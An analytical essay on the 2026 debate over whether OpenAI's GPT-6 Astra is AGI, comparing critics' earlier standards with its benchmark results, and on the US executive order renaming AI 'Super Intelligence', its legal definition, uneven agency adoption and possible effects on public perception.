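Before Astra, some researchers had already called existing models AGI, for reasons unrelated to chip sales. In February 2026 Nature published a comment by Eddy Keming Chen, Mikhail Belkin, Leon Bergen and David Danks, who work in philosophy, computer science and linguistics. Daily Nous' *Is Artificial General Intelligence Here?* quotes their conclusion that "by reasonable standards" artificial systems are already generally intelligent.

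Chen and his co-authors first argued that Turing would have accepted today's systems as intelligent. The year before, Cameron Jones and Benjamin Bergen had run a version of his test in which judges talked for five minutes with a person and a program. When GPT-4.5 was told to adopt a human persona, the judges took it for the human 73% of the time. Chen and his co-authors also pointed to the range of intellectual work that the best models can do, and asked for comparisons that aren't biased towards human ways of thinking. This call for fairness is a strong point in their favour, because we call people generally intelligent even though nobody is good at everything, and a machine shouldn't have to be perfect to qualify either.

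Blaise Agüera y Arcas, who had announced in 2023 that AGI had arrived, told Musser that language is an "AGI-complete" task, meaning that a system that masters it can attempt an open-ended range of other tasks. In people, language is separate from reasoning, and some patients who lose language after brain damage can still do mathematics or play chess. Agüera y Arcas argues that language models have no such separation.

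The blog post *Turing cycles* (2026) objects that the Nature comment slips from "general intelligence" to "AGI". Many readers expect more from AGI than breadth. Someone could accept that GPT-4.5 is intelligent in Turing's sense and still deny that it is AGI, because it can't do most people's jobs.

Quattrociocchi, Capraro and Marcus, in *Rumors of AGI's arrival have been greatly exaggerated*, reject the whole argument. They say that benchmarks test narrow skills under controlled conditions, that companies train models to do well on them, and that similar behaviour can come from very different processes. Researchers once trained pigeons to pick out photographs with people in them, and the pigeons could also do this with new photographs, but nobody concluded that they could reason flexibly. In another study, language models often gave the same final ratings of news sources as human evaluators,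 but when there was little evidence, people tended to withhold judgement while the models still gave confident answers.

The news study is the better example because it shows something the models did wrong. The pigeon example shows only that success at one task is weak evidence of general ability, which doesn't rebut an argument based on success at thousands of tasks. Quattrociocchi and colleagues also claim that supporters of AGI's arrival have redefined the term, partly by tying it to economically useful work. But Gubrud defined AGI in 1997 partly by its ability to do industrial and military jobs, so the economic meaning is as old as the term.

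### Did the critics keep to their standards?

Critics have a reputation for raising their standards whenever a machine meets them (the AI effect). To see whether Astra's critics did this, we can check what they had asked for beforehand.

In December 2024, Gary Marcus made a bet with Miles Brundage, a policy researcher who had recently left OpenAI. In *Where will AI be at the end of 2027?*, they list ten tasks and agree that success at eight would be strong evidence of general intelligence. The tasks include following the plot of a new film, learning a new video game within hours, writing legal briefs without invented cases, and making Nobel-calibre discoveries.

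In *Hot take on GPT-6 Astra*, published on the day of Astra's launch, Marcus (2026) called the model impressive and its ARC-AGI-3 result great, but said this was not proof of AGI. He wrote that, as far as he knew, no AI had yet succeeded at any of the ten tasks, and that he would like to see whether Astra could. This was consistent with his earlier position. He also credited Astra with building working models of unfamiliar games, which he had long said AI needed to do.

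*AGI Has Arrived, But It's Just Barely Competent*, by the consultancy Forrester, says that Marcus moved the goalposts by helping to write the Hendrycks definition and then switching to the ten tasks, some of which look more like superintelligence. The bet on those tasks is ten months older than the definition, so the dates don't support the charge of switching. But Forrester is right that the list is very demanding. By Marcus and Brundage's count, four tasks suit ordinary adults, two require an expert and four would stretch the most proficient humans. A system that could do everything an ordinary adult or an expert can do would still complete only six. To reach eight, it would also have to complete two of the four hardest, such as writing an Oscar-calibre screenplay and a Pulitzer-calibre book.

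Roytburg presents the list as a way to make the "well-educated adult" standard tangible, but very few well-educated adults could write an Oscar-calibre screenplay. Success at eight tasks would therefore be good evidence of AGI, but failure wouldn't be good evidence against it. With ARC-AGI-3, failure is stronger evidence against AGI than success is for it. Astra had passed the ARC-AGI-3 games without completing the list, so neither standard could settle whether it was AGI.

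| Who | Standard before September 2026 | Position on Astra |
|---|---|---|
| ARC Prize | A perfect ARC-AGI-3 score would not prove AGI | Progress, but no claim of AGI |
| Marcus | Eight of ten tasks are strong evidence | Impressive, but not shown to be AGI |
| Agüera y Arcas | An open-ended range of tasks is enough | AGI had arrived years earlier |
| Huang | Ability to create a $1 billion company | AGI, with no mention of a company |
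| OpenAI | Outperforming people at most economically valuable work | Brockman's personal view is that AGI is here |

Other critics relied on looser standards. Toby Walsh of the University of New South Wales told Information Age that he would eat his hat if nobody found trivial things that an eight-year-old could do and Astra couldn't. This is close to Chollet's standard of 2024, and people can check it. But it is very strict, since one silly failure would disqualify a model that outperformed adults at everything else. Johnson's reason for saying that Astra had not achieved AGI was that the term has no stable definition. That is a reason to withhold a verdict, but it is no more a reason to say that Astra isn't AGI than to say that it is.

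Ben Goertzel, who helped to popularise the term AGI, told Musser that Astra only did faster what he could do himself, and that it lacked a creative spark. Human-level AI only has to do what a person can do, so of these two objections only the lack of creativity bears on whether Astra is human-level. Joscha Bach, another early AGI researcher, said that a truly intelligent system shouldn't have to devour the entire internet. Astra learned the ARC-AGI-3 games in fewer moves than most people, but only after training on far more text than anyone could read. Whether it learns efficiently depends on whether that training is included in the measure.

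The economist Basil Halperin told Roytburg that AI had not reached the level of a well-educated adult. As an example, he said he had spent three hours "babysitting" GPT-5.6, Astra's predecessor, while it moved his playlists from iTunes to Spotify.

### What the verdict adds to the scores

The AGI Society, which is connected with the research conferences that Goertzel started, compared Astra with the tests that researchers had proposed over the years. These range from Turing's imitation game to making coffee in a stranger's kitchen. For the imitation game, the society had to rely on evidence from earlier GPT models, and it found that nobody had directly tested Astra on some of the other abilities. Where there were scores, they varied widely:

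| Test | What it involves | Astra's score |
|---|---|---|
| FrontierMath Tier 4 | Very hard mathematics | 97.6% |
| OSWorld 2.0 | Operating a computer | 72.6% |
| Agents' Last Exam | Complex professional tasks | 59.3% |
| AutomationBench | Office workflows | 41.4% |

These scores fit Marcus's guess that Astra would do best where a computer can check the answer. The 41.4% score would be more useful than any statement about AGI to a company deciding whether to let Astra handle its invoices.

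If a verdict follows from a model's scores by a fixed rule, anyone who has the scores learns nothing new about the model from it. The verdict can still save time, as a pass mark does for an employer who doesn't want to read exam papers. But the employer knows roughly what the exam covered, whereas Brockman and Huang didn't say what tests Astra had passed. Brockman had seen Astra at work inside OpenAI, so his opinion might have been based on more than the published results. His most useful remark was that the model could fill in forms and work through spreadsheets, often at superhuman speed, because this was specific enough for customers to check.

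Judgements about AGI also have to be consistent across similar models. On an index that combines many tests, Astra scored 61, the same as the model it replaced and five points below Anthropic's Claude Fable 5.1, according to The Next Web. If Astra is AGI because of its general ability, the index scores are at least as good a reason to call Fable 5.1 AGI.

Investors seem to have paid little attention to the word "AGI". Roytburg reports that Nvidia's shares fell 2% on the first trading day after Huang's post, though the data-centre company CoreWeave rose 15%. Halperin considers interest rates a better guide than share prices, because he expects each extra percentage point of economic growth to add about one point to real rates. If investors had expected AI to bring growth of 10% a year, real rates should have been close to 10%. They were far lower, and Astra hardly moved them. This suggests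 investors did not expect an economic transformation soon, but a model could meet Hendrycks and colleagues' definition of AGI without causing one.

According to Huxiu, the AI researcher Andrej Karpathy expects AGI to blend into existing growth so smoothly that people may not find a turning point even in hindsight. If he is right, planners need measures that change gradually. Sarma and colleagues recommend combining several imperfect indicators, such as how long AI agents can work unaided and how much AI research they can do. They warn that leading benchmarks often stop being informative within two years; ARC-AGI-3 lasted about six months.

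### Results after September

By 17 November, ARC Prize listed scores of 97% or more on ARC-AGI-3 for Anthropic's Claude Fable 5.2 and two of Google's Gemini 4 models, and 100% for OpenAI's GPT-6.2. Anyone who had called Astra AGI because it scored 99.9% now had good reason to call models from three companies AGI.

On 20 November Levent Alpöge, a mathematician at Anthropic, released a proof of the Riemann hypothesis that he had found with the company's model Claude. It is unclear whether the proof changed anyone's verdict on AGI, but it bears on standards that people had set earlier. In 2023 Sébastien Bubeck of Microsoft had imagined a future model proving the Riemann hypothesis in Lean, and Claude's proof is in Lean. Quattrociocchi and colleagues had discounted earlier mathematical results partly because some of the problems were obscure, an objection that does not apply to the Riemann hypothesis.

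The proof doesn't show that Huang was right about Astra, because a different company's model found it. The AGI Society had made the same point in September about the Navier–Stokes problem, which concerns the equations of fluid flow. According to OpenAI, a stronger internal model had produced a proposed proof, and the company had then used Astra to formalise and check it. Combining the best results of several models gives a good picture of what AI can do but overstates the abilities of any single model.

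Both results are also relevant to Marcus and Brundage's bet. One of their ten tasks is to turn published proofs into a form computers can check, though a system must succeed with all 20 of 20 papers. Another is to make Nobel-calibre discoveries "with little or no human involvement". Alpöge guided Claude's approach until near the end, so if anyone puts the Riemann proof forward, the judges will have to decide whether his guidance was too much to meet that condition.

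## From September 2026: the US government calls all AI Super Intelligence

Researchers were still arguing over whether GPT-6 Astra was AGI when the US government renamed all AI "super intelligence", a term that usually refers to something well beyond AGI. President Trump announced on 22 September 2026 that official documents would use the new name, as Walker (2026) reported in *Trump wants to rebrand AI as "super intelligence"*. A week later he signed Executive Order 14434, which the White House published as *Inaugurating The Era Of Super Intelligence* (2026).

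### What the order covers

Federal agencies must now write "Super Intelligence" and "SI" instead of "Artificial Intelligence" and "AI" in letters, public statements, websites, reports, policy papers and other documents that aren't statutes. The law firm Wiley explains in *Executive Order Rebrands AI as “Super Intelligence”* (2026) that existing laws, regulations, contracts and grants keep their wording unless someone amends them. The executive order sets no date for the switch. According to Inside the Suits' *The government stops saying AI* (2026), the order also commits the executive branch to "not acknowledge the usage" of the old terms "in any applicable setting". It is unclear what this means in practice, because officials must still apply laws that say "artificial intelligence".

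Giella (2026), in *Trump's superintelligence rebrand causes confusion among federal agencies*, quotes the reason given for the change: frontier systems can now do far more than copy or take over particular parts of human thinking. Frontier systems are the most capable ones, but the order's definition covers many others. It reuses the existing legal definition of artificial intelligence, which is a machine-based system that pursues objectives set by people and can make predictions, recommendations or decisions affecting a real or virtual environment. Under the statute, such systems also take in information about their surroundings, automatically turn it into a model, and use the model to work out options. According to Counsel Stack's *15 U.S.C. · Chapter 119*, Congress passed this definition as part of a law dated January 2021, nearly two years before ChatGPT was released.

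A very simple program can meet this definition. Suppose the canteen in a federal building wants to stop wasting food:

1. Every day a program records how many people enter the building and how many lunches the canteen sells.
2. It fits a straight line to the records and gets: lunches = 20 + 0.3 × people.
3. One morning the building expects 600 people, so the program predicts 200 lunches and recommends cooking that many.

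On a plain reading of the statute, the canteen's program is artificial intelligence, even though a clerk could do its work with graph paper. People chose its objective, it built its model automatically, and its recommendation affects what the cooks do. A new report on the canteen should therefore call the program Super Intelligence, the same term a new report should use for Claude, which found most of a proof of the Riemann hypothesis.

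"Artificial intelligence" covered the same two systems, so the old name was no more precise. But "super" sounds like a claim about performance, and people who don't know that the definition doesn't depend on how good a system is might infer a lot from the new name.

### The 60-day definition

Trump gave his science adviser, Michael Kratsios, until 28 November to propose a legal definition of Super Intelligence, along with any changes to the existing definition of AI. Eight days after the deadline, Giella still gave the 2021 statute as the definition. News searches in early December found no report of a draft. Kratsios may still have met the deadline, because he was told to send the draft to the president, not to publish it.

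If he limited Super Intelligence to frontier systems, the name would fit the reason given for it, but officials would need another name for the canteen program, most obviously "AI". If he kept the broad definition, most of the systems it covered would have none of the abilities that supposedly justified the name.

### Who uses the new name

Federal websites changed gradually. On 2 October, Inside the Suits counted 45 uses of "AI" and none of "Super Intelligence" on AI.gov, the government's site about AI. By 29 October the site had become SI.gov and didn't use "AI" at all. The White House menu had changed from "Lead the World in AI" to "Lead the World in SI", though one link to "AI.Gov" remained.

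Giella found in December that officials were mostly complying but that several agencies used both names. On one page, the State Department introduced an agreement on supply chains as its "flagship effort on Super Intelligence" and then used "AI" four times further down. The Department of Energy announced awards to advance "Super Intelligence for science", and half of the 12 projects it listed from its Office of Science had "AI" in their names. None of this clearly breaks the order, which sets no date for the switch and does not require changes to older documents.

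Some officials have also applied the name to policies that predate it. Inside the Suits notes that the White House's fact sheet refers to the previous administration's "SI policies". Read literally, this phrase would mean that President Biden had policies on superintelligence. *America's Super Intelligence Initiatives*, the new home page of SI.gov, lists an order from July 2025 under the heading "The American SI Stack", although Trump didn't adopt the name until 14 months later.

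Some politicians rejected the name. California's governor, Gavin Newsom, ordered state agencies to keep saying "artificial intelligence" despite any "rebranded or different terminology" used by the federal government. Ted Lieu, a Democratic congressman from California, guaranteed on X that from 2027 Congress would not say "SI" except for a frontier language model close to "the high bar of super intelligence". That is one member's prediction, but Congress would have to pass any new definition into law. Lieu's usage would be more informative than Trump's, although somebody would have to decide which models came close enough.

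Trump has called people who still say "artificial intelligence" "the enemy". On 27 October he wrote that the government would soon be "officially BANNING" the term. EconoTimes' *Trump Pledges to Ban ‘AI’ Term, While Existing Order Covers Federal Agencies* (2026) points out that he did not say whether the ban would apply outside the federal government. A few business leaders used the new name without having to. Michael Dell advertised "Trusted Infrastructure for Super Intelligence" the day after the order, and Elon Musk wrote "Super Intelligence (fka AI)", where "fka" means "formerly known as".

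### Is it a better name?

According to *Trump orders US agencies to call AI 'super intelligence'* (Stanciuc, 2026), Trump's main argument is that "artificial" makes the technology sound fake. The White House adds that the old name implies that the tools merely copy human thinking. These objections have some merit, because artificial light is real light but artificial flowers aren't real flowers, and "artificial intelligence" doesn't make clear which sense applies. People have long complained about the name, as Roger Needham did in the 1970s. But "machine intelligence", which researchers have used for decades, would solve this problem without implying anything about ability.

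Guy Zidkia, who runs a company called mylo AI, told Giella that the word "super" reflects the industry's move from specialised programs to more versatile ones. That move is real, and the word suits the best systems of 2026 better than it would have suited those of 2021. However, Zidkia defines superintelligence as surpassing the best human minds in virtually every field. That would be a bold description of GPT-6 Astra, given its low score on office workflows, and it is plainly false of the canteen program.

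Critics object that the term already had a meaning. Croxton (2026), in *'Super Intelligence'*, calls it "an existing term of art", and Tech Times UK's *Trump's 'Super Intelligence' Rebrand Creates A Bigger AI Problem* (2026) says that it already describes hypothetical machines that exceed human capabilities. Bostrom defined it in roughly that way in 1997. A government can define its terms as it likes, but this definition is a problem because the older meaning is still used in the same debates, often by the same people.

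Politico, quoted in Political Wire's *Trump Signs Order Renaming AI to ‘Super Intelligence’* (2026), described the order as an effort to rebrand the technology "amid calls to rein in its development". The timing is consistent with that description, but it doesn't establish what Trump intended. If he wanted to calm the people making those calls, the name was an odd choice, because many of them want to ban superintelligence.

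### Banning superintelligence, promoting Super Intelligence

Six days before Trump signed the order, Roll Call's *AI ‘superintelligence’ ban proposed by Casar, Sanders* (2026) reported that Senator Bernie Sanders and Representative Greg Casar wanted to ban superintelligence and set up a Department of Artificial Intelligence. They used the terms in the usual way, "artificial intelligence" for the whole field and "superintelligence" for one especially dangerous kind. In November Trump wrote that he was "100% in favor of Super Intelligence (SI)". In early December Sanders called AI a "national emergency" and again asked Congress for a ban.

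These two positions are partly about different things, though they sound like opposites. Someone could want federal agencies to use more fraud-detection software, which is Super Intelligence under the order, and also want to outlaw machines that greatly exceed human minds. Sanders will seem to want to ban spam filters if voters apply the order's definition to his proposal, and Trump will seem to welcome without reservation machines that outthink everyone if they apply Bostrom's definition to his post.

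The official spelling, two capitalised words, is supposed to distinguish the government's term from the industry's. The two sound the same in speech, though, and writers are already dropping the distinction. Giella explains that the industry writes one word and Trump two, but the headline on her article has "superintelligence rebrand". The summary above *AI by any other name?* (Dickey, 2026), a lawyer's guide to the order, also uses one word for the government's term.

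SI.gov uses "Super Intelligence" in more than one sense. The site says America is "in a race for *Super Intelligence*". By the order's definition the country has had Super Intelligence for decades, so a race for it makes sense only if the phrase means something that nobody has built yet. The same site promotes a Super Intelligence competition for schoolchildren. Alexandr Wang, Meta's chief AI officer, has warned about keeping control of superintelligence "1000x smarter" than humans, and a parent who has read that warning could reasonably wonder whether the children will be working with such a system.

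Courts should have less trouble than voters, because a bill can define its own terms, as Hawley and Blumenthal's does. Courts could have more trouble if Congress replaced "artificial intelligence" with "Super Intelligence" throughout federal law and then banned "superintelligence", because the law would then contain two nearly identical terms with very different meanings.

Companies already have a milder version of this problem. Dickey expects them to see "SI" in federal documents while state laws, contracts and their own policies continue to use "AI". A firm that sells the same hiring program to a federal agency and to the state of California may have to describe it differently to each. If its contract with a supplier requires disclosure of any "AI", the firm will also want to ensure the supplier doesn't treat a product labelled "SI" as exempt. Wiley warns that federal terms may diverge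 from those in international standards. The National Institute of Standards and Technology, whose voluntary guidelines many companies follow, has said it is updating its communications to include the new name.

If support for banning superintelligence fell in 2027, pollsters might not know whether people had become less worried about superhuman machines or had started to think the question was about ChatGPT. Pollsters can avoid this ambiguity by describing the system instead of naming it, as Bryson Gillette did in 2025.

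### What the name may do to people's judgements

The best-known figure about the new name comes from a poll on Trump's own social network. Stanciuc reports that Trump asked his followers to choose between "super intelligence" and "superior intelligence", and that 65% of more than 50,000 votes went to the first. The voters were self-selected, and they couldn't vote to keep "artificial intelligence". Even with a perfect sample, the poll would have shown only which name people liked better, not whether the name made them trust a system more, fear it more or want stricter rules for it.

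Earlier experiments with labels suggest how the new name might affect judgements. In Schwarz and Bless's model, calling an ordinary program Super Intelligence puts it in that category, so people should assimilate it to the category, judging it more capable. Trump seems to reason this way himself, going from the name to a claim about ability and then to a worry. On 4 December he said, "It's not artificial, it's super," then added that it might sometimes be "too super" and that this called for some care.

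Langer and colleagues found that people trusted a system least to evaluate an employee when it was called "artificial intelligence", even though the name sounded competent. So if an agency announces that Super Intelligence will check claims for benefits, applicants may expect fewer mistakes but object more strongly to a machine making the decision. The government means the name to celebrate the technology, but it could increase support for regulating it. People may also expect more from the technology because of the name and be more disappointed when they use it, as in Khadpe and colleagues' experiment with descriptions of a chatbot.

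Other evidence suggests that the new name will have very little effect. In Langer and colleagues' first study, a system's name made no significant difference to how well people thought it would do particular tasks. GovAI found no detectable difference between support for carefully managing "AI" and support for carefully managing "robots".

These results may not carry over, because participants in those experiments had no reason to care who had chosen the words. Most Americans who hear "Super Intelligence" from an official will probably know that it was Trump's idea, and their opinion of him may affect their reaction more than the word "super" does. Many will also translate it back into "AI", which they will still hear from journalists and companies that the order doesn't bind. And the experiments tested only a few minutes' exposure, whereas a name that people see for years can lose its force,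 as "super" has in "supermarket". If that happens to "Super Intelligence", the name will stop inflating people's opinion of ordinary programs, but warnings about superintelligence may also start to sound less serious.

The kind of experiment that could test "early AGI" could also test "Super Intelligence", with an extra group to separate the effect of the term from the effect of its link to President Trump. The first group would read that a program for checking benefit claims is "AI", the second that it is "Super Intelligence", and the third that it is "Super Intelligence, the name President Trump chose". The researchers should record which party each participant supports, because a rise in trust among Republicans and an equal fall among Democrats would otherwise look like no effect. They should also ask the second group at the end who introduced the name, since anyone who already knew would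 effectively belong in the third group.
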